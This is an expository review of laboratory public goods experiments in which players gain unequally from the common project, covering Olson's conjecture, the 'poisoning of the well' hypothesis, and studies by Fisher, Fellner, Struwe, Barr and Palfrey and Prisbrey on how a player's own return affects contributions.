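# Laboratory Evidence on Public Goods Games with Heterogeneous Valuations

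## The public goods game and what a higher valuation changes

A public good benefits every member of a group, including those who did not pay for it. For example, a dam that holds back a river protects every house in the valley. Economists, psychologists and political scientists use a laboratory exercise called the public goods game to study how people pay for such goods. A few people, usually strangers, each receive some tokens and decide how many to keep and how many to put into a common project. The experimenter then pays every member of the group, including those who put nothing in, a return on all the tokens in the project.

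In most of these experiments, all the players gain equally from the project, which is seldom true outside the laboratory. Reuben and Riedl, in *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, give the example of dams along the Mississippi, which are worth more to people who live close to the river than to those further away. In a smaller body of work, researchers build such differences into the game and observe whether the players with the most to gain contribute more.

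### The linear game

The tokens a player receives are the endowment. What a player gets back from one token contributed by anyone, relative to the value of keeping a token, is the marginal return (in full the marginal per capita return, or MPCR). A player's earnings in one round are then:

earnings = endowment − own contribution + (marginal return × total contributions)

Player i earns π_i = y_i − c_i + α_i Σ_j c_j, where y is the endowment, c is the contribution and α is the marginal return. The game is linear because each additional token adds the same amount, however many tokens the project already holds.

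Two conditions turn this into a dilemma. Every player's marginal return must be below 1, so that anyone who gives a token gets back less than it was worth. The players' returns must also sum to more than 1, so that each token given raises the group's total earnings. A player who cares only about their own earnings will then keep every token, even though the group would earn more if everyone gave.

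One of Reuben and Riedl's treatments has three players with 20 tokens each and marginal returns of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.50. The first is the high-valuation player and the other two are low-valuation players. They form a mixed group, unlike a uniform group, whose members all have the same return. Each return is below 1 and the three sum to 1.75, so both conditions hold.

| Who gives all 20 tokens | High-valuation player earns | Each low-valuation player earns | Group total |
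|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Everybody | 45 | 30 | 105 |
| Only the high-valuation player | 15 | 30 | 75 |
| Only the two low-valuation players | 50 | 20 | 90 |

Everyone does better when all give than when nobody does, though the high-valuation player gains 25 tokens and the others 10 each. In the bottom two rows, only some players give. A high-valuation player who gives alone ends up 5 tokens worse off than if nobody had given, while the other two gain 10 each. If only the two low-valuation players give, they break even, and the high-valuation player, who kept everything, gets the whole gain.

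When the high-valuation player gives one token, that player gets back 0.75 and so loses 0.25, while the other two receive 0.50 each, or 1.00 in total. When a low-valuation player gives one, that player gets back 0.50 and so loses 0.50, while the others receive 0.75 and 0.50, or 1.25 in total. The high-valuation player therefore loses less by giving a token, but the token also benefits the others less than one from a low-valuation player would, because more of the benefit returns to the giver.

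The net effect of these two changes depends on what the player cares about. A player who minds only the cost has half as much reason to hold back at a return of 0.75 as at 0.50. A player who wants to do others the most good per unit of personal sacrifice also has more reason to give from the high position, where the others receive 4.00 for each unit sacrificed, against 2.50 from a low position. But a player who considers only how much each token benefits the others has slightly less reason to give from the high position. A player who wants only the largest group total has no reason to care who gives, since the group nets 0.75 from every token, whoever contributes it.

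*Heterogenous Demand for Public Goods* (Fisher, Isaac and colleagues, 1995) lists the marginal return among the features that reliably move contributions, either close to zero or well above it. In a uniform group of three, raising everyone's return from 0.50 to 0.75 lowers the cost of giving a token from 0.50 to 0.25 and raises the benefit to the other two from 1.00 to 1.50. Both changes favour giving. In a mixed group, a high-valuation member gives up less per token than a low-valuation member, but the token also brings less benefit to the rest of the group. Results from the older experiments with uniform groups therefore cannot simply be applied to the high-valuation member of a mixed group.

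### Why self-interest implies zero from both types

Free-riding is benefiting from others' contributions while giving little or nothing. In a single round of the linear game, a player who wants only money does best by contributing nothing. Keeping a token instead of contributing it raises the player's earnings by 1 minus the marginal return, a gain of 0.25 for the high-valuation player and 0.50 for the others. The gain is the same for the first token and the twentieth, whether the others give 0 tokens or 40, so contributing nothing is what game theorists call a dominant choice.

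Standard theory predicts that high-valuation and low-valuation players will behave the same way. Free-riding is half as profitable at a return of 0.75 as at 0.50, but it is still profitable, so a player who cares only about money will free-ride in both cases. If experiments find a difference, some players must either misunderstand the game or care about something other than money.

Repetition does not change this as long as the number of rounds is fixed and everyone knows it. Suppose the group plays ten rounds. No rounds follow the tenth, so the one-round argument applies and everyone gives zero. In the ninth, players know that everyone will give zero in the tenth whatever they do now, so they give zero too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round, and so on back to the first.

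This backward argument is much more fragile than the argument for one round. It requires every player to be selfish, to expect the others to be selfish, and to expect them to reason the same way at every step. A selfish player who suspects that a groupmate will match contributions may profit by giving in the early rounds and stopping near the end. Positive contributions in round two are therefore weak evidence of kindness, while those in the last round, or in a one-round game, are much better evidence if the player understood the game.

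The argument also fails when players don't know which round is the last. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, work out the equilibria (outcomes in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy) for several games with unequal players. Their linear game has a single equilibrium when played once, in which nobody contributes, but infinitely many when repeated indefinitely. In four of their five linear two-player set-ups, these include one in which both players give everything, sustained by strategies such as contributing the same fraction of one's endowment as the partner did in the previous round. Giving nothing is still an equilibrium, so repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain.

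The incentive to contribute also depends on whether the game is linear. Wang and colleagues also study a threshold game, in which the group receives a fixed reward only if contributions reach a set level. Even a selfish player in a single round may want to contribute if doing so lets the group reach that level. The difficulty is then agreeing on who gives how much.

### How money creates a valuation

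Participants have no natural reason to value a laboratory project, so the experimenter gives them one by paying them for it. Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, set out this method as induced value theory. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, states its underlying assumption that, when a choice is costless, people prefer the option that pays more. If this is true, the experimenter can make one player value the project more than another by paying the first 0.75 per token in the project and the second 0.50, without knowing how much either player likes money.

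Smith answers the complaint that valuations set by an experimenter are artificial by comparing them to company shares. A share has no use in itself, and people want it because it entitles them to money under stated conditions. Experimental instructions create the same kind of entitlement. Setting valuations also gives researchers much more control. A researcher who studies a real dam has to estimate what it is worth to each household, and households may understate its value to lower their bills.

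Smith concedes that this method gives the experimenter less control over what people want if they care about the rewards of others, through a sense of equity, altruism or envy. His usual remedy is to tell each participant only his or her own payoffs. Reuben and Riedl instead showed every player the returns and the earnings of the other two after each round. That suits their purpose, since people can hardly follow a norm of fairness between unequal players without knowing who is who. But it means that the 0.75 in the example determines what a player receives from the project, not what the player wants. The conclusion that players give nothing assumes that they want only their own money and understand the rules. A positive contribution is evidence against one of those assumptions, not against the logic of the game.

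### Valuation is neither wealth nor productivity

Writers often use "heterogeneous groups" or "inequality" to mean different things. Valuation is how much a player gets out of the project. Wealth, in these games, is the endowment, which limits how much a player can put in. Productivity is how much one player's contribution yields for everyone. The differences are easiest to see in the effect of a single token. The wealth rows below come from a Reuben and Riedl treatment in which one of three players has 40 tokens and the other two have 20 each, all with returns of 0.50. The productivity rows come from a two-player game by Wang and colleagues, in which the experimenter multiplies one player's tokens by 1.9 and the other's by 1.3 and splits the result equally.

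| Who gives the token | Cost to the giver | Benefit to the others in total | Net gain to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-valuation player | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Low-valuation player | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Richer player | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Poorer player | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| More productive player | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Less productive player | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

A rich player can contribute more tokens, but each one has the same cost and return as a poorer player's. To separate the effect of having more tokens from that of being able to contribute more, Reuben and Riedl run another version in which the player with 40 tokens may contribute no more than 20. Experiments have not settled how unequal endowments affect contributions. Of the seven that Reuben and Riedl list, three found lower contributions than under equality, two found higher ones and two found no effect.

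Contributing costs a more productive player less and benefits the partner more, so self-interest, generosity and concern for the group total all favour that player's giving more. Contributing also costs a player with a higher valuation less, but, as the first two rows show, it benefits the partner less than the partner's contribution benefits that player.

There is evidence that this difference affects behaviour. In *Heterogeneity and cooperation*, Kölle (2015) compared groups whose members differed in valuations, groups whose members differed in productivity (which he calls capabilities), and uniform groups. Unequal valuations harmed cooperation, while unequal capabilities helped to sustain it. His main explanation, which the table also suggests, is that contributions affect the other members' payoffs differently in the two kinds of unequal group. This is only one experiment, but it is reason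 enough not to use findings about rich or productive players as evidence about players who value the good more.

### Olson's conjecture and the claim to test

The idea that those with the largest stake end up paying predates the experiments. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act for their common interest unless someone coerces them or offers them a separate reward. As Ostrom recounts, this became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Olson made an exception for small groups, especially those with unequal members. An owner of vast estates saves far more from a cut in property taxes than the owner of a cottage, and may find it worth paying for the whole campaign for the cut. Once he does, the cottager enjoys more of the good than he would have bought for himself, and pays nothing. Olson called this a "surprising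 tendency for the 'exploitation' of the great by the small", and added that he intended no moral judgement by the word "exploitation".

Olson calls a group privileged if at least one member gains from contributing even when nobody else does. In the linear game, that requires a marginal return above 1. If the high-valuation player's return rises from 0.75 to 1.10, each token contributed returns more than one token to that player. A selfish player in that position contributes all 20 tokens and earns 22, while the other two keep their tokens and earn 30 each. Olson expected this pattern, in which the member who values the good most provides all of it and earns the least.

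Olson's reasoning does not apply when the return is 0.75, because no member of the example group would provide the good alone. That makes it what he called an intermediate group, one small enough for members to notice who is contributing. He said only that such groups may or may not obtain the good, and that they need some coordination to do so. His theory therefore does not imply the popular extension of his conjecture, that a member with a larger interest will carry more of the burden even when giving is a personal loss. That claim has to rest on evidence about how people behave.

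The common summary of that evidence is that high-valuation players give more than low-valuation players, rarely give everything, and withdraw when others free-ride.

These parts need separate tests, since any one could be true without the others. The average difference between types might hold in the first round and vanish by the last. Partial giving could reflect several motives, or confusion about the rules. The claim about withdrawal is the hardest to establish. It assumes that players cooperate conditionally, giving more when others give more and less when others give less. But contributions would fall over ten rounds in much the same way if players were ignoring one another and slowly learning that giving loses money. Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2012) therefore asked for conditional as well as unconditional contributions, in groups of two players with a high return and two with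 a low one.

Olson's theory gives a reason to doubt the withdrawal. He thought a large member's threat to cut back would seldom be credible, because the cut would hurt the large member more than the small ones. That holds when the large member's own benefit from the good exceeds what it spends, but not in the dilemma, where a high-valuation player who withholds a token gains 0.25 and reduces each other player's payoff by 0.50. Withdrawal there hurts the free-riders, but it equally hurts any low-valuation player who was still giving.

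## Giving players different returns and comparing what they contribute

An experimenter can test whether high-valuation players give more than low-valuation players by putting both types in one group and comparing their contributions. The experimenter can create the difference between types by changing either what a token earns in the project or what it earns when kept, because both affect a player's marginal return. Two experiments can therefore use identical marginal returns and still give players different reasons to contribute.

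### Changing the project or changing the kept token

Reuben and Riedl varied what the project paid each player and held the value of a kept token the same for everyone. Fisher and colleagues instead varied the value of a kept token. Their project paid each of the four group members 0.6 cents for every token contributed. Two members earned 2.0 cents for each token they kept, so their marginal return was 0.30. The other two earned 0.8 cents, so theirs was 0.75.

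The table below shows what one token is worth under each method, with two players at each return. Amounts are in cents. Where the return from the project varies, a kept token is worth 1 cent.

| What the experimenter varies | Who gives the token | Cost to the giver | Benefit to the others in total | Net gain to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project | High-valuation player | 0.25 | 1.35 | 1.10 |
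| The project | Low-valuation player | 0.70 | 1.80 | 1.10 |
| The kept token | High-valuation player | 0.20 | 1.80 | 1.60 |
| The kept token | Low-valuation player | 1.40 | 1.80 | 0.40 |

Giving costs the high-valuation player less under both methods. When the kept token varies, a high-valuation player's token also adds four times as much to the group's total earnings, so a player who wants the largest total has a reason to give more when in the high position. That reason doesn't exist when the project varies. If high-valuation players give more in the design that Fisher and colleagues used, they may be responding to their own low cost, to the larger gain for the group, or to both.

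The two methods also differ in which players earn more. When the value of a kept token varies, the low-valuation players start with more money. They earn 2.5 times as much as the high-valuation players if nobody gives, and all four earn the same if everybody gives everything. When the return from the project varies, everyone earns the same if nobody gives, and the high-valuation players earn 2.5 times as much if everybody gives everything. A player who dislikes unequal earnings could therefore want full contributions when the kept token varies and none when the project varies.

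### What the group gains and what its members know

Researchers also compare mixed groups with uniform ones to learn whether the mixture itself changes behaviour. The comparison is hard to interpret if one group gains more from each token than the other. A mixed group with returns of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.50 gains 1.75 from each token, while a uniform group with returns of 0.50 gains 1.50. If the mixed group gives more, the cause may be the inequality or just the higher total return. The experimenter can hold the total at 1.50 by using returns of 0.75, 0.375 and 0.375. But the low-valuation players then have a lower return than members of the uniform group, and that alone could explain any drop in their giving.

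Contributions also depend on what players know about one another's returns. If the experimenter tells players only their own return, their contributions mostly reflect that return and what they see others give. If everyone knows who gains more, players can also judge who ought to give more and guess what others expect of them. This public version is closer to a village where everyone knows whose house stands by the river, but it mixes players' responses to their own return with their responses to other people's. Only an experiment that runs both versions can separate the two.

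### Uniform groups at 0.30 and 0.75

The returns of 0.30 and 0.75 come from Isaac and Walker's *Group size effects in public goods provision* (1988), which changed the return for everyone in a group at once. Players at 0.30 usually ended up giving close to nothing, while players at 0.75 usually settled on giving some but not all of their tokens. Fisher and colleagues report that in the last round, the groups at 0.30 gave on average 3.65% of their tokens and the groups at 0.75 gave 26.35%.

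Neither self-interest nor a wish to encourage later giving can explain a gap in last-round contributions, but what players saw in earlier rounds could. By the last round, players with a return of 0.30 had typically watched contributions dwindle, while players with a return of 0.75 had seen their groupmates keep giving. People who respond to what others give would then contribute very different amounts, even if the return had mattered only at the start.

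Raising the return for the whole group also gives each player reason to expect larger contributions from the others, but a high-valuation player in a mixed group cannot count on them.

### Two types in one group

Fisher and colleagues therefore formed ten groups of four, each with two players at a return of 0.30 and two at 0.75. All the participants had already played the game with other people in training sessions. Each group played ten rounds, then the experimenters switched the low-valuation and high-valuation players, and the same four people played ten more. The instructions said that a kept token was not necessarily worth the same to everyone, but not that its value actually differed, and each player learned only his or her own value.

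High-valuation players contributed more on average in all twenty rounds. The gap was statistically clear in only one of the ten rounds in the first sequence, but in all ten in the second, by the fairly lenient standard that the 90% confidence intervals around the two averages did not overlap.

The swap makes this much more convincing than a single sequence would be. If the more generous people had happened to start in the high positions, the gap should have reversed when they moved to the low ones, but it did not. Fisher and colleagues also counted strong free-riders, players who gave less than a third of their tokens on average. Each of the 40 participants held both positions, and 35 of them (87.5%) were strong free-riders in the low position, compared with 15 (37.5%) in the high position.

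It's less obvious why the gap was so much clearer after the swap. Players had just seen their own kept token gain or lose value, which may have drawn their attention to it. Someone who moves from 0.30 to 0.75 may also react to the improvement as well as the new level. The swap also changes the mix of valuations among a player's groupmates. A low-valuation player has one low-valuation and two high-valuation groupmates, but after moving up has two low and one high. For this reason, Fisher and colleagues did not report how much each individual changed, and called for experiments that would separate the effects of a player's own return and other people's returns.

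They also count each player's contribution in a round as a separate observation. Four people who play together for twenty rounds influence one another, so the forty players form only ten independent groups, and the intervals understate the true uncertainty. Even so, a gap in the same direction in every round, before and after a swap, is good evidence that a player's own return matters when the value of a kept token varies.

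Whether high-valuation players contribute more also depends on how contributions are measured. Fisher and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Isaac, McCue and Plott (1985), with five high and five low demanders in each group of ten. The high demanders gave more money, but not a larger share of their Lindahl optimum, the amount each would pay if payments matched personal benefits. This difference doesn't arise in the linear game, because the group does best when every player gives every token, whatever their return. A high-valuation player and a low-valuation player who each give half the endowment fall short of that optimum by the same number of tokens. Outside the laboratory, a larger stake often implies a larger fair share, so someone can pay more than their neighbours and still pay less than their fair share.

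### Poisoning of the well

High-valuation players can give more than their low-valuation groupmates but less than they would among other high-valuation players. Fisher and Schatzberg found a similar pattern in 1988 in the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player either cooperates or doesn't. Players whose reward for cooperation was high cooperated more than partners whose reward was low, but less than they did when their partner's reward was also high. Players with low rewards behaved the same with either kind of partner.

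"Poisoning of the well" is the conjecture that high-valuation players in public goods games contribute less when they are grouped with low-valuation players. If it is true, a group that takes in low-valuation members loses both because the newcomers give little and because the members who care most cut back. The opposite possibility is "seeding", in which the high-valuation players' example leads everyone else to contribute more.

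Fisher and colleagues tested for both by comparing their mixed groups with four-person uniform groups from Isaac and Walker's experiments. High-valuation players gave less than their uniform-group counterparts in 16 of the 20 rounds, but the difference was not statistically significant in any round. Low-valuation players gave more than their counterparts in 15 of the 20 rounds. The difference was significant in three of these, and in all three the uniform groups' contributions barely varied. Among high-valuation players, 37.5% were strong free-riders in the mixed groups and 25% in the uniform groups, but this difference was not significant either.

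The same people play all twenty rounds and a low start tends to persist, so a count of sixteen is less striking than it would be if the rounds were independent. Fisher and colleagues also ran two tests that compared averages over a whole sequence. With these, they more often found that high-valuation players gave significantly less in mixed groups, but both tests also treat successive rounds as independent.

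In the first five groups, high-valuation players showed some signs of poisoning during the first ten rounds, though not after the swap. The experimenters wondered whether these players had forgotten that returns might differ, so they explicitly reminded the other five groups before each sequence. The effect largely vanished, but they wrote that it "remains a mystery to us".

The researchers ended up more sceptical of both poisoning and seeding than they had been at the start. Their doubt that poisoning is a general rule seems justified, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The uniform groups were also a weak comparison, because they came from earlier experiments and the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two kinds of group.

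The mixed groups contributed an amount between the two uniform baselines in 18 of the 20 rounds. This would happen if each player responded only to his or her own return. It would also happen if high-valuation players gave a little less than they would in a uniform group and low-valuation players gave a little more, as people who partly match their groupmates would.

Other experiments give poisoning some support. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1992) gave every player a new value for the kept token in each round, and found contributions much closer to the selfish prediction than Fisher and colleagues did. Fisher and colleagues counted this as evidence for poisoning, but warned that the designs were too different to compare directly. Kölle's finding that unequal valuations reduced cooperation is also consistent with poisoning, but a lower group average does not by itself show whether the high-valuation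 players were the ones who cut back.

### Telling players who is who

*The Relation between Information and Heterogeneous Ability in Joint Projects* (Fellner, Iida and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment that varied what players knew about one another. The players differed in productivity rather than valuation. The experiment put 162 students at Jena into groups of six and gave each player 17 tokens in each of 15 rounds. A token from a high-productivity player was worth 3.99 tokens in total to the others who benefited from it, and one from a low-productivity player was worth 1.33.

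Fellner and colleagues separated a token's benefit to others from its cost to the giver, which earlier work had confounded. When Tan (2008) raised a player's return to 0.9, for instance, that player's token benefited the others more and also cost the player less to give. In Fellner and colleagues' experiment, players earned nothing from their own tokens, so giving one cost every player the same, exactly one token. Each player also benefited from the contributions of two other players of each type, so neither type gained more from the project than the other.

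In all three versions of the experiment, players saw every individual contribution after each round, without names. These are the average contributions as a share of the endowment:

| What players knew | High-productivity players | Low-productivity players |
|---|---|---|
| Their own productivity | 43% | 42% |
| Also that the group had three players of each type | 50% | 59% |
| Also which type had made each contribution | 62% | 50% |

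High-productivity players gave more than low-productivity players only when everyone could trace contributions to types. When players knew that the types existed but couldn't tell who had given what, low-productivity players gave more. In an earlier version of the same study, *Heterogeneous Productivity in Voluntary Public Good Provision*, Fellner, Iida and colleagues (2011) predicted that full information would strengthen any pattern found in the partly informed groups, but the pattern reversed. They suggest that the more productive players gave more because others could judge them by a standard for their type, and not out of a private concern for efficiency.

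This may be so, but the statistical support depends on the method. In a regression on all 2,430 individual decisions, the fully informed high-productivity players gave more than the low-productivity ones, by about 15% of the endowment. But those decisions came from only 27 groups, whose members watched each other for 15 rounds. When Fellner and colleagues used group averages instead, with nine groups in each version, they found no significant gap between the types in any of the three versions. The reversal is interesting enough to justify repeating the experiment with many more groups.

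Fellner and colleagues also offer their result as an explanation for the puzzling result in the first five groups, on the grounds that those players had only a vague idea that returns differed. The 2011 version describes poisoning of the well as high types giving less than low types, and it presents the reversal in the partly informed groups as a replication. Fisher and colleagues used the term for high-valuation players giving less than their counterparts in uniform groups. On average, their high-valuation players gave more than the low-valuation ones in every round. Fellner and colleagues had no uniform groups, so they could not test for poisoning in that sense. Information may still be part of the explanation, since the effect's disappearance coincided with the explicit reminder.

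Fisher and colleagues never told anyone who had which return, and high-valuation players gave more even though others could not identify them. A player with a high return loses less money by giving a token, and can see this without knowing anyone else's return. When a player's token is worth more only to others, giving it costs the player no less money, so that player may care more about whether anyone is watching.

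### Doubling the return in a single decision

Isaac and Walker, Fisher and colleagues, and Fellner and colleagues all studied people who met the same groupmates repeatedly. Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024) studied one-time decisions in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*. In their main study, uniform groups of four had a return of either 0.4 or 0.8, and each participant chose once how much of 100 units to give. The participants were members of the British public, Austrian students online and Austrian students in a laboratory.

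Doubling the return from 0.4 to 0.8 did not raise contributions. People with the higher return gave 0.69 percentage points less (95% confidence interval −6.42 to 5.04). Average contributions were between 40% and 50% of the endowment in every condition, so the lack of an increase was not because everyone was free-riding regardless of their return.

Doubling the return on a fixed endowment also doubles what each player earns if everyone gives everything, from 160 units to 320. To keep these earnings at 160, Struwe and colleagues ran a third condition with a return of 0.8 and an endowment of 50. Participants in this condition gave 4.72 points more than at a return of 0.4, with an interval from −0.88 to 10.33. The difference is not statistically significant, but a modest increase remains possible. A separate study with 640 contributors also found no significant effect of the return, though with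 less precision. In that study, the project also benefited people who could not contribute to it.

Participants predicted about the same contributions from others at both returns, and those who expected more from others gave more themselves. Struwe and colleagues suggest one explanation, that people who base their giving on what they expect from others will not respond to a higher return unless they think others will. Their other explanation is that a contribution can't serve as a signal when there are no later rounds for anyone to respond in.

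This contradicts a good deal of earlier work, in which similar increases raised first-round contributions by 17 to 30 percentage points. For example, van den Berg, Dewitte and colleagues (2020), in *How the incentive to contribute affects contributions*, tested twelve returns in groups of three whose members all had the same return. They recruited 648 Americans online, 54 for each return, and gave everyone new partners in each of ten rounds. In the first round, people gave 38% of their endowment at the lowest return, 0.367, and 68% at the highest, 0.833. Averaged over all rounds, contributions rose steeply up to a return of about 0.55 and hardly at all above 0.7.

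Both experiments used strangers, and both have a first decision to compare, so their results do conflict. van den Berg and colleagues' participants knew that more rounds would follow, even if with other people, and Struwe and colleagues think this may be enough to encourage strategic thinking from the start. Those participants had also played two practice rounds, so their first paid decision wasn't quite their first encounter with the game. Struwe and colleagues had about 240 people in each condition and fixed their main analysis in advance. Their result should carry more weight for decisions that people make only once, but it has little bearing on groups that interact repeatedly.

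It also does not directly test mixed groups, because everyone in these groups had the same return and nobody saw a different one. Doubling a whole group's return also makes each unit contributed more useful to the other members. That does not happen when the project pays only some members more.

People in a mixed group may also compare their return with other members' returns. Players who see only their own return of 0.8 have no particular reason to think it high, but if they know that two groupmates get half as much, they may feel obliged to give more, or may give less because they expect those groupmates to free-ride. So high-valuation players could give more than their groupmates even if uniform groups do not respond to the return at all. Struwe and colleagues undermine the case for predicting that gap from a general rule that higher returns bring more giving.

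### Farmers and an electric fence

Barr, Owens and Perera (2017), in *Collective action when public good returns are heterogeneous*, ran a single-decision game with 404 smallholder farmers in Sri Lanka, where elephants damage crops. The researchers described the public good as the upkeep of an electric fence around the village. In groups of 12 to 16, each farmer either kept 400 rupees or contributed them. Each contribution paid every member a return of 40, 60 or 80 rupees. In uniform groups all members had the same return, and in mixed groups half had 40 and half had 80. Farmers in mixed groups knew that some others had a different return, but not how many.

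A farmer's own return had no detectable effect on contributing. Raising it from 40 to 80 rupees lowered the estimated chance of contributing by about one percentage point. This is evidence against the claim that high-valuation players give more, but two features of the design weaken it. First, a farmer who contributed lost 360 rupees at the low return and 320 at the high one, so doubling the return reduced the loss by only a ninth. For Fisher and colleagues' players, the loss fell from 70% of a kept token's value to 25%. Second, the farmers had to give all or nothing, so someone who would have given a little more at the higher return could not.

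In the mixed groups, 49.5% of farmers contributed, compared with 38.2% in the uniform groups. Farmers with the high return were also more likely to contribute in mixed groups than in uniform groups where everyone had that return. This is the opposite of poisoning of the well, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level. There were only seven mixed sessions. When Barr and colleagues allowed for farmers in the same session not being independent, and controlled for differences between individuals and communities, the advantage of mixed groups shrank to between 3 and 6 percentage points and was at best marginally significant.

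They also asked the same farmers how many hours they would work to help build a real fence. Farmers with more at stake offered more hours. One additional incident of crop damage a month was associated with 1.3 more hours, and a ten-point increase in the share of income from farming with 0.4 more. Barr and colleagues conclude that people who expect a high return contribute more, but people who expect a low return do not contribute less. Only the survey supports the first part of that conclusion. Nobody had to do the work they offered, and farmers who lose more crops to elephants may differ in other ways from farmers who lose fewer. But the survey concerns a good whose value the farmers knew from experience, and the differences in stake were probably much larger than 40 rupees.

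Results conflict on whether mixed groups give more or less overall. Barr and colleagues list Reuben and Riedl among those who found higher contributions under unequal returns, and Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier among those who found lower ones. Differences in design probably explain some of the conflict, since a mixed group that gains more from each token has an advantage unrelated to inequality. The farmers' mixed groups had an average return of 60 rupees, the same as the middle uniform condition, so the project was no more valuable to the group as a whole.

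A common explanation for the lower contributions is that members with unequal benefits disagree about how much each should contribute. Otten, Buskens and colleagues (2020) tested this explanation in *Heterogeneous groups cooperate in public good problems despite normative disagreements* and found that mixed groups cooperated even though their members disagreed.

Most of these experiments also give players only one way to object to unequal returns, which is to keep their tokens. *Equality and efficiency shape cooperation in multiple-public-goods provision problems* reports five experiments with 900 participants, who had two public goods to choose between. They gave more to the one with the higher return, and more to one that paid everyone equally than to one that paid some members more than others. A low contribution to an unequal project may therefore come from someone who objects to how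 it divides its benefits and would have contributed to a more equal one.

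## Separating self-interest, concern for others and mistakes

A high-valuation player who gives more than a low-valuation player may be no kinder. Suppose two people would each pay up to 30 cents to give others a dollar. They join a three-person group where a token is worth $1 to whoever keeps it, and each token contributed earns one member $0.75 and the other two $0.50 each. If one of the two people has the high return, giving a token costs that person $0.25 and brings the others $1.00, which is worth $0.30 to the giver, so this player gives. If the other has a low return, giving a token costs $0.50 and brings the others $1.25, which is worth only $0.375 to the giver, so this player keeps it. They choose differently because giving costs the high-return player less, even though both care equally about others.

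A player with a higher return also loses less money by contributing by mistake, and a smaller loss is easier to overlook. High-return players could therefore contribute more than low-return players even if everyone is selfish but careless. Expectations could also widen this gap. Players who know only their own return may assume that everyone has the same one. Those with a high return would then expect others to contribute more, and would give more themselves if they like to match others' contributions.

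Any of these could explain the gap that Fisher and colleagues found. A gap due to mistakes should shrink as players learn the game, and one due to expectations should shrink once high-valuation players see how little the others give. If high-valuation players give more because kindness costs them less, the gap could last.

### A new price in every round

*Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Palfrey and Prisbrey, 1993) separated kindness from mistakes by changing each player's cost of giving from round to round. At Caltech, groups of four played sequences of ten rounds, and each person played four sequences with different groups. Before every decision, each player privately received a new value for a kept token, equally likely to be anything from 1 to 20 francs (the laboratory currency). A token put in the project paid every group member 3, 6, 10 or 15 francs, depending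 on the sequence. Everyone knew the range of private values, so players had no reason to assume that others shared theirs.

This let the researchers plot contributions against the price of giving, which is the value of a kept token divided by what the project pays each member per token contributed. The price is the inverse of the marginal return, so it is 1.33 at a return of 0.75 and 3.33 at a return of 0.30. When the price is below 1, even a selfish player earns more by contributing a token than by keeping it.

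A selfish player who makes no mistakes gives everything below a price of 1 and nothing above it. Some people may also get satisfaction from the act of giving, regardless of how much good it does, which economists call warm glow. They follow a cut-off rule too, but stop giving at a higher price. Random error makes contributions fall gradually as the price rises instead of dropping all at once. The price around which contributions fall therefore measures generosity, and how gradually they fall measures random error. An experiment with one fixed return provides only a single point on this curve, so it cannot distinguish the two.

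The design also exposes some plain mistakes. Players kept tokens in 4% of the decisions where giving would have earned them more. When the project paid 3 francs and a kept token was worth more than 12, contributing cost the giver more than the whole group gained. Inexperienced players still contributed 4% to 8% of the time in these cases, but experienced players almost never did.

A cut-off of 1.1, barely above the selfish one, fitted the pooled decisions best and misclassified 12.5% of them. When Palfrey and Prisbrey fitted a smooth curve instead, they estimated higher cut-offs of 1.64 for inexperienced players and 1.40 for experienced ones. They also found the cut-off that best described each player in each sequence, and it was the selfish one in 56% of cases. That share is somewhat inflated because they chose the cut-off closest to the selfish one whenever several fitted equally well.

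Players gave 37% of their tokens at a return of 0.75 and 5% at a return of 0.30. Because chance determined each player's return in each round, this difference is strong evidence that people respond to their own return. The results are much weaker evidence of kindness, because plain mistakes were about as common as giving at the lower return.

### More free-riding, and little decay

Isaac and Walker's uniform groups contributed more than Palfrey and Prisbrey's at both returns, giving 50% and 20% of their tokens. Only 9% of Isaac and Walker's players behaved selfishly in all ten rounds, compared with 45% of Palfrey and Prisbrey's. Part of that difference is an artefact, because in half of Palfrey and Prisbrey's sequences players had only one token per round and had to give all or nothing.

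Different procedures or participants don't seem to explain the rest. When Palfrey and Prisbrey ran a session in which everyone had a fixed return of 0.30, contributions started high and then fell, much as Isaac and Walker's had. They also asked whether private values discourage generosity, since nobody can recognise a kind contribution without knowing what it cost. But free-riding was, if anything, slightly higher in two sessions where they revealed everyone's values. They concluded that "we simply do not know" why the results differ.

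They mention that a new value in every round may help people learn faster or keep them from getting bored. A price that keeps changing may also draw attention to what each token costs. If so, the design makes people more calculating, and its low estimates of generosity may not apply to people whose stake in a project stays the same for years.

Players' mistakes offer a better explanation for the lack of decay. In the standard game a selfish player gives zero, so mistakes can only raise contributions, and contributions fall as players make fewer of them. When giving sometimes pays, mistakes can also lower contributions, so making fewer of them need not change the average. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1996), in *Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments*, tested this with 48 students in Barcelona. The students gave about 3.58 of their 9 tokens in both the first five rounds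 and the last five, but their choices became more consistent. When the researchers excluded decisions in which giving paid, contributions declined.

The Barcelona students were also not generous on average. The typical cut-off was the selfish one, and about as many players had a lower cut-off as a higher one. Staying with the same group did not raise the cut-off, so there was no sign that players gave to encourage others to give later.

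### Warm glow or concern for what others receive

Warm glow and concern for others' earnings both raise the cut-off, but only the effect of concern for others grows with the project's payoff. Suppose one player values a franc received by someone else at a tenth of a franc. If the project pays each player 6 francs per token, contributing a token brings the other three players 18 francs in total. This player values that at 1.8 francs, and so gives whenever a kept token is worth less than 7.8 francs. A second player who gets a warm glow worth 1.8 francs per token has the same cut-off. If the project pays 15 francs instead, the first player's cut-off rises to 19.5 francs but the second's rises only to 16.8.

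*Anomalous Behavior in Public Goods Experiments* (Palfrey and Prisbrey, 1997) found warm-glow effects that varied between people and were small on average. It rejected any effect of concern for others' earnings.

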